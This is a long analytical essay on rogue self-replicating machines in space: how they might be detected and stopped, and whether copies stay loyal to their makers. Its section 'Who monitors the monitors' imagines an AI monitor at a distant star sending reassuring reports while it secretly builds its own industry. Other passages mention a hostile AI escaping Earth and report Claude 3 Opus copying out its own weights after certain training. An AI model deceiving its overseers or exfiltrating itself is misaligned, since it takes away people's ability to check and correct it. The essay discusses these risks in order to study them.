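People have already looked for replicators that another civilisation might have sent. Ellery reports that researchers have found no artefacts on the Moon, which a NASA spacecraft has mapped at half-metre resolution, although nobody has explored its lava tubes. Optical searches of points near the Earth and Moon where a small object can stay for a long time also found nothing. Ellery argues that a self-replicating machine would have to be fairly large and therefore hard to hide, and he would search the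 asteroids for old mines and unusual amounts of certain clays.

These searches have covered very little of the Solar System in detail. Ellery counts about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids as candidates, and spacecraft have visited only a handful of asteroids of any kind. A probe as small as Armstrong and Sandberg's would also be extremely hard to find before it started to build. The lack of evidence makes it unlikely that a large industry is operating nearby today, but doesn't rule out a small or dormant machine.

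Around other stars, astronomers can look only for industry on an enormous scale. A Dyson swarm that captured most of a star's light would re-emit the energy as infrared radiation, strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Ellery reports that infrared satellites have found no evidence of such swarms. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains that a wide search is worthwhile because a spacefaring species could fill its galaxy in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. If a species had ever begun to spread this way, its waste heat might now be visible across its whole galaxy.

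This method would find a rogue replicator very late. Suppose a swarm becomes noticeable from another star once it uses 1 percent of its own star's light, which is about 4 × 10^24 watts for a star like the Sun. A factory already using 1 GW would have to double another 52 times to reach that level, but would then need only 6.6 more doublings to use all of the star's light. Smaller mining operations would be even harder to recognise. Ellery expects their dust to look like the dust that natural collisions leave around many stars.

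### How far away help can be

A warning travels at the speed of light, but the response usually travels much more slowly. The table assumes that a rogue replicator doubles every year and that help sets out as soon as the warning arrives. It also assumes that help travels at 30 kilometres per second within the Solar System, about as fast as the Earth orbits the Sun, and at half the speed of light between stars.

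| Location of the replicator | Delay of the warning | Travel time for help | Growth before help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3.6 hours | almost none |
| An asteroid in the belt at its closest | 14 minutes | 3 months | 20 percent |
| The Kuiper belt | 5.5 hours | 6.3 years | 80-fold |
| A comet 10,000 times as far away as the Sun | 58 days | 1,600 years | until materials run out |
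| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | about 6,600-fold |
| A star ten light years away | 10 years | 20 years | a billionfold |
| The far side of the galaxy | up to about 100,000 years | up to about 200,000 years | until materials run out |

For the Moon and the asteroid belt, the response time depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the factory and how close the nearest suitable ship is, and hardly at all on the delay of the warning. If the factory doubles every month instead of every year, it grows tenfold in about 100 days. A ship moving at 30 kilometres per second covers about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun in that time, so it would have to start within that distance of the factory. The incumbents would therefore need ships at several places around the belt, as well as telescopes that can see what the Sun hides from the Earth.

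Faster ships would make a large difference in the outer Solar System, but not between the stars. Even if help travelled at almost the speed of light, a warning from the nearest star and the journey there would together take about eight and a half years. In that time, a replicator that doubles yearly would grow about 360-fold, from 3,000 tonnes when someone at that star reported it to about a million tonnes when help arrived. If nobody was there to report it, astronomers here might not detect it until it was using a noticeable share of the star's light.

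A warning is even less useful if the replicator sends out fast probes. Light from the launch of a probe ten light years away would reach us only about 37 days before the probe itself, if it travelled at 99 percent of the speed of light.

Monitors at home or spread around the Solar System can therefore protect the planets and the asteroid belt, provided that ships are close enough to act on their warnings. The distant comets would need monitors nearby, as would every other star that someone might reach. At another star, a monitor that could only report home would be nearly useless. It would need the authority and means to act on its own, or a partner in the same system that had both. Whether it could destroy what it found would depend on the weapons available.

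### Who monitors the monitors

JordanStone reaches a similar conclusion about the whole galaxy. To prevent galactic catastrophes, a governing system would have to spread before settlers or at least alongside them, know every way such a catastrophe could happen, observe any activity that might lead to one, and have the power to stop it. Because signals take so long to cross the galaxy, the system would probably consist of superintelligent AIs that act independently but coordinate with one another.

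The delay that makes such monitors necessary also makes them hard to supervise. Suppose one at the nearest star starts to build its own industry. If another monitor there reports this, people in the Solar System learn of it 4.2 years later, and an order to stop takes another 4.2 years to arrive. If none does, the first monitor can keep sending reassuring reports until its industry is large enough to see from another star. By then it may control most of the resources in its system.

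Within the Solar System, different people can control the telescopes and the ships. A government could publish its observations so that rivals could check them, and a telescope that sent out false alarms could do little harm unless somebody with weapons believed them. An attack based on bad evidence would still be possible, but nobody would have to trust a single machine both to gather the evidence and to decide whether to attack.

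Designers could keep some of this separation at another star, for example by requiring two independently built monitors to agree before either acted. But both would be far from anyone else who could correct them, and a shared fault or purpose could make the safeguard fail. The replicator would also keep growing while the monitors tried to agree.

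## Attack and defence: whether a replicator that has been found can be stopped

Finding a rogue replicator achieves little unless somebody can then stop it. On Earth's computers, stopping it is usually easier than finding it, because the owner of an affected machine can switch the machine off. The main exceptions are copies whose hosts want to keep them. In space, the replicator may be months or years away and may have had time to arm itself. Whether anyone can still stop it depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend.

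Incumbents defend when a rogue replicator attacks them, but they become the attackers when they try to remove one from an asteroid or star system it already holds. If space strongly favours defence, established powers are fairly safe from conquest, but so is a rogue replicator that has had time to build defences.

### A war between two galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a detailed case that defence has the advantage in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (November 2025). He imagines a war between two roughly equal civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. Both have reached the limits of technology and can use most of their galaxy's energy, but neither can break the known laws of physics, for example by travelling faster than light. Millidge, who points out that he is not a physicist, considers three weapons.

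The first is the laser. Its beam travels at the speed of light, so the target gets no warning. Millidge imagines lasers around many stars converging on a region a few hundred kilometres across with a combined power of about 10^35 watts, the output of some 260 million Suns. He says this would vaporise the Earth in ten microseconds. By his own figures it would take about a millisecond, but the difference has no practical importance.

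The laser's weakness is that it must be aimed using old information. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough that the attacker can still hit them, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then. Millidge therefore expects a cautious civilisation to extract the hydrogen from its stars and use it to fuel billions of habitats on shifting orbits. Living this way wastes some energy, and minds spread over a large volume think more slowly because signals take longer to cross them.

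The second weapon is a projectile moving at nearly the speed of light. It can carry sensors and steer towards a moving habitat, but it arrives after the light from its launch. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a projectile from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after that light. A small push sideways will make it miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it.

A defender who wants a one-tonne projectile at that speed to miss by 100 kilometres could push it sideways when it is one light hour away. It would then have about 4,000 seconds left to fly, so a sideways speed of 25 metres per second would be enough. Even if the pressure of laser light supplied the whole push, the energy needed would be only about a seven-millionth of the projectile's kinetic energy.

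Pushing the projectile in time is much harder. A telescope at the habitat would detect it passing the one-light-hour mark only 400 seconds before impact. A laser fired at that moment would reach it with about 210 seconds left, so the push would have to be 19 times as strong. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to 36 seconds. The defender therefore needs armed outposts far from what it is protecting. Even a defender with plenty of energy could run out of time if an attacker sent enough projectiles and decoys.

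The third weapon is an invasion fleet, which Millidge thinks is the weakest because it has to slow down. A rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 240 tonnes of fuel to brake each tonne of ship from half the speed of light. Its exhaust points at the defenders and may stay visible for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, but it would also give off radiation. Any surviving ships would then face defenders who have had millions of years to build up industry across the whole galaxy.

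Millidge concludes that an attacker would lose more than it gained by conquest, so each galaxy would probably remain with whoever settled it first. The two main exceptions he allows are an attacker that hates its enemy enough to accept the loss, and one that surprises a young civilisation that still keeps everything around a few stars. Wiblin, retelling the argument for 80,000 Hours, stresses that humanity is even more vulnerable, since it lives on a single planet with a predictable orbit. He thinks another civilisation is very unlikely to attack in the next thousand years, because none has in the past billion years, and that people could have backups on random orbits by then.

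Replicators weaken the argument against invasion. An invader that can copy itself doesn't need a fleet, and the 30-gram probe that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed would be far harder to see while braking than a fleet. Millidge allows for this in his war scenario, where the attacker bombards the defender for millions of years and then sends small von Neumann probes to multiply in the wreckage. Wiblin thinks a galaxy-wide monitoring system could find and destroy these probes if it has enough spare parts to keep working under bombardment.

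### What a laser can hit

A laser beam spreads out however well its makers build it. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) gives the standard formula for this, though the spot sizes it calculates are about 1,000 times too large. If light of wavelength *λ* leaves an aperture (a mirror or an array of lasers) of diameter *D*, the radius of the spot at distance *L* is

*r* = 1.22 × *λL*/*D*.

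The table applies this to light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 100 kilometres in radius. It also shows how far a target can move out of the way if it changes its speed by one metre per second (less than walking pace) just after the light that the gunner sees leaves it.

| Target | Aperture needed | Age of the information when the beam hits | How far the target has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
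| The asteroid belt at its closest | 3 metres | 28 minutes | 1.7 km |
| The Kuiper belt | 70 metres | 11 hours | 40 km |
| The nearest star | about 500 km | 8.5 years | 270,000 km |
| Andromeda | about 290 million km | 5 million years | 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun |

Millidge suggests that apertures thousands of kilometres across would be enough for Andromeda, but according to the table, the aperture would have to be almost as wide as the Earth's orbit. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies this problem but gives a size hundreds to thousands of times larger than its own formula yields. Its objection to Millidge's idea of sheltering behind a black hole seems right, because a black hole's gravity bends passing light towards the line directly behind it.

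A civilisation that had surrounded its star with collectors might be able to build an aperture as wide as the Earth's orbit. Lasers would have to fill most of the disc, since scattered ones would send most of their light away from the target. They would also have to stay in phase to within a fraction of a micrometre. A smaller aperture could still destroy a planet. If every laser had an aperture 5,000 kilometres wide, the spot would be almost 6 million kilometres in radius and the Earth would receive only about a millionth of the power. With 10^35 watts in the beam, that would still tear the planet apart in less than an hour. The correction therefore makes small moving habitats safer but does little to protect planets.

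Millidge argues that a habitat is protected when an attacker's information about its position is old, but this protection disappears within the Solar System. In the asteroid belt, the beam from a three-metre aperture can cover a spot that the habitat has no time to leave. If the habitat were at the nearest star, the attacker would need about seven million spots to cover everywhere it might have gone. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Deudney, who similarly expects giant lasers to deliver destructive energy across the inner Solar System about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, but not across the much greater distances beyond.

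Engineers have already proposed a laser array large enough to reach the nearest star. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes DE-STAR, a square array with versions numbered by size. DE-STAR 0 is one metre on a side, and each later version is ten times wider than the last. An early news release described DE-STAR 6, which is 1,000 kilometres on a side (twice the width in the table), as a way to propel spacecraft. Centauri Dreams also reports a study by Hibberd of how far away such arrays would have to be for the Earth to be safe from them. If a power builds one to explore the stars, its neighbours may be unable to distinguish this from preparation for an attack on them.

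### From equal galaxies to a small rogue

Unlike the galaxies Millidge considers, a small rogue replicator in a half-settled Solar System is much weaker than the incumbents and close enough for them to hit. But most of what the incumbents own is on planets, where it is vulnerable, and Millidge's defenders devote large resources to avoiding that. Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, with only a slight advantage for defence.

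The incumbents' numbers may be enough to outweigh a large defensive advantage if they act early. Let *F* be the strength the incumbents can send, *m* the rogue's strength at the start, and *k* the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of defence. The incumbents can remove the rogue as long as its strength is below *F*/*k*. If the rogue doubles every *T* years and *F* stays the same, that gives them

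*t* = *T* × log₂(*F*/(*km*)).

If the incumbents can send a million times the rogue's starting strength and the rogue doubles every year, they have about 20 years to stop it when an attacker needs only to match the defender's strength. They have about 17 years if an attacker needs ten times the defender's strength, and ten years if it needs 1,000 times. A strong advantage for defence therefore shortens the time available, but the incumbents can still stop a rogue they find early.

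A factory may also survive a hit. A one-gigawatt laser with an aperture three kilometres wide could heat a spot 100 metres in radius in the asteroid belt to more than 500 °C. That would ruin solar panels and most electronics on the surface, but machinery beneath several metres of rock would probably survive. A ship or projectile would then have to destroy what was left. A projectile travelling at 30 kilometres per second carries about 100 times the energy of its own weight in TNT, but it may still leave some machinery working deep inside a large asteroid.

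A replicator is also harder to eliminate when it is spread over more sites. If each attack has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying everything at one site, the incumbents have a 90 percent chance of clearing ten sites but only a 37 percent chance of clearing a hundred. One surviving factory could start again, so the incumbents would have to keep watching even after an apparent victory.

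### An Earth that stays at home

The defenders could also lose because they never expanded into space. Suppose governments and companies control powerful AI systems that defend the Earth, but nobody has authorised those systems to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped from Earth could then use the rest of the Solar System without competition. It might steer a large asteroid towards the Earth or build a laser with a beam wider than the planet. To be safe, the defenders would need enough resources to defeat any weapon an attacker could build from the resources left unclaimed.

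To double the energy that reaches the Earth, the laser would need about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, roughly half a billionth of the Sun's output. The Earth would then warm by about 50 °C, according to a simple calculation that ignores changes in clouds and ice. A rogue that started with one gigawatt and doubled its power every year would have enough after 27 years. An AI that stayed on Earth and ran on sunlight could never match the laser's power, which would equal that of all the sunlight reaching the planet.

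But the defenders would have an advantage at first. A huge, thin mirror is fragile, and a projectile from Earth might wreck it using a tiny fraction of the resources needed to build it. The builder would have to protect the mirror long before it was finished. Earth's defenders would therefore probably win an early fight if they were watching and willing to shoot, but they would probably lose if the fight started after the rogue had spent decades building up its industry. To keep their advantage, they wouldn't have to settle everywhere, but they would need weapons in space and enough industry there to replace their losses.

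### Dangers with no known defence

JordanStone claimed in a 2025 essay that offence eventually wins in conflicts between star systems, which is the opposite of Millidge's view. The essay's main example of a weapon that would beat every defence was vacuum decay.

Here "vacuum" means a low-energy state that the fields filling empty space can settle into. Our vacuum may be like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside, stable unless something pushes it over the rim and into the valley below. Enough energy in a small enough volume could push one spot into a lower-energy state, which would then spread outwards as a bubble at nearly the speed of light. Matter as we know it could not survive inside. The first sign of the bubble would arrive almost together with it, so nobody could see it coming, and there would be no object to shoot down or deflect.

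JordanStone guessed that vacuum decay has a 50 percent chance of being possible, and treated it as certain to end a galactic civilisation if somebody started it. JordanStone considered strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that would convert ordinary matter on contact, more manageable because a very advanced civilisation might push it away with gravitational waves. A commenter on the essay was less worried about all the dangers it listed, arguing that most of them either have a defence or depend on shaky assumptions about physics. For example, most modern theories of time travel wouldn't let anyone erase a civilisation's past, because they allow only self-consistent histories.

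JordanStone later shifted towards the view that defence has the advantage, but cautioned that the size of the advantage matters and is hard to estimate. One defence in the 2026 essay is a field of debris around each star system. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a collision with a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT, so even sparse debris could stop a fast projectile. The debris would be much less effective against a probe that braked first, and the defenders' own ships would have to avoid it.

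Despite this change of view, vacuum decay remained among the four dangers that worried JordanStone most. The only escape JordanStone suggested was to move away at nearly the speed of light until the expansion of the universe put the bubble permanently out of reach. If vacuum decay is possible, no balance of weapons will protect anyone from an actor that is able and willing to cause it.

JordanStone thinks triggering it might take at least the energy of a star. That could still leave time to act, because a rogue with a one-gigawatt factory that doubled every year would need about 58 years to capture the Sun's whole output. Incumbents who routinely destroyed rogues while they were small would therefore also stop them from triggering it. They could not rely on this if it took much less energy, or if the actor was an established power that already owned a star.

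### Active shields against microscopic replicators

Lasers and projectiles are of little use against microscopic replicators scattered through soil or living things. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed fighting them with "active shields", populations of tiny machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells, searching their surroundings for dangerous replicators and destroying them. Unlike a wall, such a shield could pursue replicators and adapt to new ones.

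A shield must destroy replicators faster than they multiply. If a population doubles in time *T*, it shrinks only when the average replicator survives for less than about 1.44 × *T*. For the airborne "grey dust" that Freitas described, which doubles every 32 minutes, the limit is about 46 minutes. For his simplest replicator, which copies itself in 100 seconds, it is about 144 seconds. The yearly inspections he proposed might find a slow invasion but could not contain a fast one. A shield against fast replicators would need far more defensive machines or a way to concentrate them where an outbreak began.

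Bill Joy, a computer scientist, objected in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous. It might attack the living world, just as an immune system can attack the body it protects. Scattered mistakes would do little harm, because organisms constantly lose and replace cells. A flaw shared by every machine in the shield would be much worse, especially if the machines could copy themselves.

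Defences might also come too late. Bostrom argued in 2002 that a destructive microscopic machine would probably be much easier to develop than a global shield against it. An attacker needs only one design that works, whereas a shield has to recognise unfamiliar designs and already be in place everywhere. Even if shields eventually gave defenders the advantage, the period before they were ready could be dangerous. Drexler proposed that responsible developers build the shields first, which requires them to keep their lead for long enough. Nobody has built either the replicators or the shields.

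### The dispute over Earth orbit

Earth orbit is the only part of space where states already have weapons and valuable targets. Many strategists think it favours attack. Satellites follow predictable paths and have nowhere to hide, and objects in orbit move so fast that even a small piece of debris can destroy a satellite. Satellites also lack the prepared positions and nearby supplies that can help a defender on land.

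The American officer Bradley Townsend (2018), in *Space*, questions this view and explains how such a belief can sustain itself. What a military believes about attack and defence determines its doctrine, doctrine determines what it buys, and those purchases reinforce the belief. A force that expects attackers to win will tend to buy weapons for striking first, and its rivals will respond to those weapons.

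The balance also depends on how a power builds its satellites. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence. For example, a $10 million interceptor costs far less than the billion-dollar satellite it destroys, but using 1,000 of them to destroy 1,000 satellites worth $1 million each costs ten times as much as the satellites. A weapon that harms many satellites at once, such as a nuclear explosion in orbit, could reverse this advantage.

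Both sides may be right about different targets. A few large satellites are easy to cripple, while thousands of small ones are expensive to destroy and quick to replace. A rogue replicator that has spread to many sites would have the same advantages, and it could build its own replacements.

### The likely advantage at each scale

The confidence ratings below are rough judgements. Only the first two rows concern systems that people have actually built.

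| Scale | Likely advantage once someone has found the rogue or attacker | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's computers | Defenders, if they control the machines | Fairly high |
| Earth orbit | Attackers against a few large satellites, defenders with thousands of small ones | Medium |
| Microscopic replicators on Earth | Defenders against slow replicators, unclear against fast ones | Low |
| Solar System, small rogue | Incumbents, if they have weapons within reach | Medium |
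| Solar System, rogue with many sites or a large industry | The rogue, especially against incumbents confined to Earth | Low to medium |
| Neighbouring stars | Slightly in favour of whoever already holds the system | Low |
| Neighbouring galaxies | Strongly in favour of a prepared civilisation that already holds its galaxy | Medium, if known physics is a good guide |
| Vacuum decay, at any distance | The attacker | High if it is possible, which nobody knows |

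## Whether copies and colonies stay loyal to their makers

If a power sends out a million replicators and every copy does what its makers want, the copies and their makers count as one actor. If each copy acts independently instead, the world gains a million actors, and the risk that accumulates across independent actors could be about a million times larger.

Copies can diverge from their makers in three ways. The description that a parent uses to build its offspring can acquire errors. An intelligent copy can change its own design or goals on purpose. Two copies that start with identical values can also come to act differently because they have different experiences. Engineers have very good methods of preventing copying errors, but these do little about deliberate changes or different experiences.

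### Keeping the description intact

Suppose a replicator's description is a file of a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes), and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping before the machine next uses the file, for example because of radiation. A machine that kept only one copy would build its offspring from a description with about 1,000 errors.

Now suppose the machine keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. A bit comes out wrong only if it has flipped in at least two copies, and the chance of that is about 3 × (10^−9)^2. With five copies, at least three must have flipped, and the chance is about 10 × (10^−9)^3. The last column of the table is for 100 billion replications, roughly one for every star in the galaxy.

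| Copies compared | Chance that a given bit is wrong | Wrong bits per replication | Wrong bits in 100 billion replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−9 | 1,000 | 100 trillion |
| 3 | 3 × 10^−18 | 0.000003 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 10^−26 | 10^−14 | 0.001 |

With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit anywhere in the galaxy is about one in 1,000, assuming the copies fail independently and the machine repairs them often. If it waited 1,000 times as long between repairs, there would be about a million wrong bits.

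A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, can catch errors that get past the vote. Before it builds anything, the machine recalculates the checksum and compares it with the original value. If the two don't match, the machine can look for a better copy or refuse to build. A 64-bit checksum would miss about one random error in 18 billion billion.

Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), argues that error-correcting codes can reduce copying mistakes to any level the designers choose. A computer only has to flip a bit back, whereas a living cell must spend energy to physically repair its DNA. Engineers already use such codes to protect spacecraft memory and transmissions from probes such as Voyager.

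Codes and votes can't correct a mistake in the original design. All five copies contain the same mistake, so comparing them shows no difference, and the checksum matches. If there is a 1 percent chance that the design contains a flaw that will one day make the machine ignore its orders, comparing more copies doesn't reduce that chance. Accurate copying also preserves hostile orders. A probe like the one Stross imagined could pass them on unchanged for millions of years.

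### Sagan and Tipler on runaway probes

Sagan and Newman's 1983 warning about self-reproducing probes largely concerned mutation. According to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), they feared that a mutated probe might destroy its makers' home planet, or escape every limit on its reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams notes that they assumed the probes would multiply much faster than Tipler had assumed.

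Tipler had already answered the objection that copies could mutate dangerously in the paper his critics were attacking. He accepted the danger but thought engineers could build in restrictions so basic that any mutant would be unable to function from the start. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough.

Other critics doubted that any such safeguard could last. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that the machines would eventually stop recognising one another and cannibalise their neighbours for parts. They argued from thermodynamics that an infallible machine would need infinite energy, but the makers don't need an infallible machine. In the example above, going from one copy of the file to five cuts the expected number of errors by a factor of 10^17 and requires only five times the storage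 and some extra computing.

Wiley also compares probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, whereas a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a "cancer" among probes should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk, even without careful engineering. His estimate holds only if a probe copies itself as reliably as a cell does. The body also has an immune system that destroys many abnormal cells, but a mutant probe at an empty star would have nothing nearby to destroy it.

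### Errors in the machines themselves

Self-replicating factories can get worse with each generation even if their software is copied perfectly. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that factories cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy, so a slightly inaccurate factory builds a slightly worse one, which builds a worse one still. Biologists once worried about the same problem in ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. Their models showed that errors level off if accuracy is above a critical threshold, but otherwise build up until the system collapses. Living cells normally operate above the threshold.

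Kowald illustrates the collapse with a deliberately simple model. After *n* generations a probe works at a fraction *S* = *q*^*n* of its original quality, and the time it needs to replicate is

*T* = *k* / (*S* − 0.1).

Replication therefore gets slower as quality falls and stops when *S* reaches 10 percent. Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, a 5 percent loss per generation, and chooses *k* so that the first replication takes 500 years. The probes fail after about 45 generations. If each generation travels five light years at 1 percent of the speed of light, they get 100 light years from their starting point in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to travel the next 100, and never get past 225 light years.

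This result depends heavily on the length of each journey. Ellery says that probes need only 23 generations to spread through the galaxy. If each made three copies, that would produce about 94 billion probes, but many would have to fly thousands of light years instead of five. At Kowald's rate of loss, a probe of the 23rd generation would keep 31 percent of its original quality, well above the point of failure.

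Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that never degrades, but argues that nobody would want to, because more accurate factories are larger and slower, and makers who live for at most a few thousand years care mainly about nearby stars. This does little to protect a balance of power, since a single maker with longer plans would be an exception, and an AI system might not have a limited lifespan. Where Kowald's argument applies, the result is mostly feeble machines, which are less of a threat than disloyal ones.

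### Probes that prey on one another

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that if mutant probes began to consume other probes, they might keep the total number low, which could explain why we see none.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea with the equations biologists use for predator and prey animals. He simulated predator and prey probes travelling between neighbouring stars in a network of 500. The prey multiply using local raw materials, while the predators multiply only by consuming prey. In his simulations, the two populations either settle at steady levels or rise and fall in cycles. With one set of parameters for a single star, the prey settle at about a twentieth of the number that local resources could support. Forgan concludes that too many probes would survive for predation to explain why we see none.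 His simulations start with predators already present, so they don't address how likely predators are to arise.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutant probe would still be able to mine asteroids. A fox starves without rabbits, but a predatory probe doesn't need prey. Let *x* be the number of original probes and *y* the number of mutants. In simplified notation, their model is

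d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *m*)*x* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *gy* + *cxy* + *mx*.

Here *a* is the originals' growth rate, *m* the rate at which they turn into mutants, and *b* the rate at which mutants destroy them. The mutants grow at rate *g* on raw materials alone, after allowing for breakdowns, and gain a further *cxy* from eating originals. The originals decline once the number of mutants, *y*, exceeds (*a* − *m*)/*b*. Because *g* is positive, this always happens eventually, even if *m* is zero and the mutation occurred only once. The originals then die out, and the mutants spread about as fast as the originals would have.

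This would be much worse for the makers than Forgan's result, because the galaxy would be full of probes that don't recognise the originals as their own kind. But Chen and colleagues define a predator as the side that gains from an encounter, so their model assumes that mutants win. A mutant among a million loyal probes that could recognise it and act together would more likely be the prey. The model also assumes that any probe is equally likely to meet any other. Wiley argues that predators could rarely catch probes that spread outwards at full speed, because the predators must also stop to replicate. Mutants might therefore replace the originals near home while loyal probes kept expanding at the frontier.

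Chen and colleagues advise against one safeguard, a "kill" code that disables any probe whose ability to recognise its own kind has drifted too far. They warn that if the code were linked to recognition, one mutation could affect both how a probe recognises its relatives and how it feeds. That might produce predators that eat only the original probes, which would limit the growth of the whole population. Chen and colleagues want the number of probes to keep growing, whichever kind survives, but a government worried about losing control would probably prefer a population that stopped growing.

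### Copies that change on purpose

A checksum does not stop an intelligent machine from rewriting its own description, because the machine can calculate a new checksum to match. The makers could require a digital signature that only they can produce. But a physical replicator also builds its offspring's computer, and could build one that does not check the signature.

A power might have good reasons to let its copies change themselves. The former American diplomat Michaud notes that an interstellar probe must be able to adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Its AI might change during a long flight as it connected information in new ways, and new instructions would take years to reach it. A power that didn't let its copies improve themselves might also fall behind a rival that did.

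*To evolve or not to evolve* proposes strict limits on self-replicating machines for building on the Moon. It would fix the weights of their neural networks so that they cannot learn, prevent them from transmitting to one another, and use error-correcting codes to stop them from evolving. These limits may suit a lunar factory, which people can supervise from Earth. But a probe that could neither learn nor ask for help would struggle at an unfamiliar star, and machines that cannot communicate cannot report a neighbour that has gone wrong.

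Wiley would instead rely on intelligence, arguing that a brilliant probe should be able to recognise when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. As a test, he suggests that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant, wise humans exploring the galaxy and turning into a cancer, we should not expect it of advanced probes either. This assumes that the probe's goals are as benign as those of the wise humans, but a probe that had changed its own goals might judge a loyal copy to be the abnormal one.

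### The same values in different places

Copies can come into conflict without any change to their software or goals. Suppose two identical AI systems at neighbouring stars each have the goal "protect my colony", and both colonies need the same comet. Because "my" refers to a different colony for each system, the same goal makes them rivals. A goal such as "protect all colonies equally" would avoid this. Even then, a copy that had survived a raid might favour a first strike that a copy with peaceful neighbours considered reckless.

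Tests of current AI models show that copies with identical weights can behave differently. In Palisade's break-in tests, GPT-5.4 refused to take part in some runs and attempted the break-in in others. Such differences can come from randomness in how a model generates text, so they don't show that the copies held different values or would diverge over years of separate experience.

In the earlier experiment with Claude 3 Opus, training on documents about harmful retraining made the model far more likely to copy out its own weights. Every copy made from the changed weights would inherit this tendency, so copies might fail together.

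### Reasons for values to converge or drift

Distant civilisations might end up with similar values because they discover the same moral truths or run similar AI systems. JordanStone adds that they might face the same evolutionary pressures and incentives, since nobody gains from a catastrophe that destroys everyone.

The appeal to moral truth is incomplete, because a civilisation might know what is right and not do it. Powers with the same incentives can also come into conflict, as when two neighbours each do best by claiming an empty star system first. If colonies agreed not to destroy the galaxy, that would protect against the worst disasters, but they could still fight over asteroids.

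Isolation makes colonies less likely to converge. Colonies that hear from one another only every few decades may settle questions differently, and later generations have no memory of the founders. A reader of Michaud's essay pointed out that a human colony can also be seen as a self-reproducing machine, whose descendants might become aggressive. Error-correcting codes would not help in that case, because people do not inherit their values as stored data.

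Selection may favour disloyalty even if nobody intends it. Suppose loyal probes spend 100 years at each star checking their work and waiting for instructions, and one lineage stops doing so. After ten stars it is 1,000 years ahead and can claim the next star first, so its descendants will settle a growing share of the frontier. Selection can work only on differences that copies inherit. Good error correction removes nearly all the accidental ones, but deliberate design changes would still introduce some.

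The number of independent actors depends heavily on the rate of drift. Suppose a power founds 100,000 colonies, and each has the same chance per century of breaking away for good. If that chance is 0.01 percent, about 1,000 colonies will be independent after 10,000 years, compared with about 63,000 if it is 1 percent. JordanStone lists the speed at which values drift across isolated colonies as an unresolved question, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

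### Failing one at a time or all together

Making every copy identical greatly reduces the chance that one will defect alone, but a single flaw can then turn them all against their makers, leaving no loyal copies to help. JordanStone gives the example of a virus that cripples an entire civilisation through shared infrastructure. An attacker who captured one copy could study it for years, and any trick that worked on it would work on the rest.

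Designers can reduce this danger by having machines of different designs check one another. Suppose a colony needs two of its three controllers to agree before it acts, and each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If all three controllers use the same design, the chance that the vote fails is 1 percent. If separate teams design them and their mistakes are independent, the vote fails only if at least two of the designs are flawed, and the chance of that is about 0.03 percent.

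Mistakes are rarely that independent. The teams may have learned from the same textbooks or misunderstood the same instruction. If a tenth of the risk comes from mistakes that all three designs share, the chance of failure is about 0.12 percent, which is about an eighth of the chance with identical controllers but four times the chance with fully independent ones. Adding more designs could not bring it below 0.1 percent, because the shared mistakes would remain.

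JordanStone expects the safest arrangement to lie between complete uniformity and complete independence, with enough separate colonies to survive a common failure and few enough to coordinate or monitor. The right number depends on how easily colonies can defend themselves and which galactic dangers are real, so JordanStone thinks a civilisation would have to keep revising it.

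## How a limit on replication could be enforced

A maker who fears that its copies' goals will drift can design them to need outside help to multiply. This works well against accidents, because a machine that runs out of something it needs will stop, whatever its goals have become. But it doesn't restrain anyone who builds a replicator without the limit, so rival powers that agree on a limit also need a way to find unauthorised replicators and somebody able to act against them.

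### Limits built into the replicator

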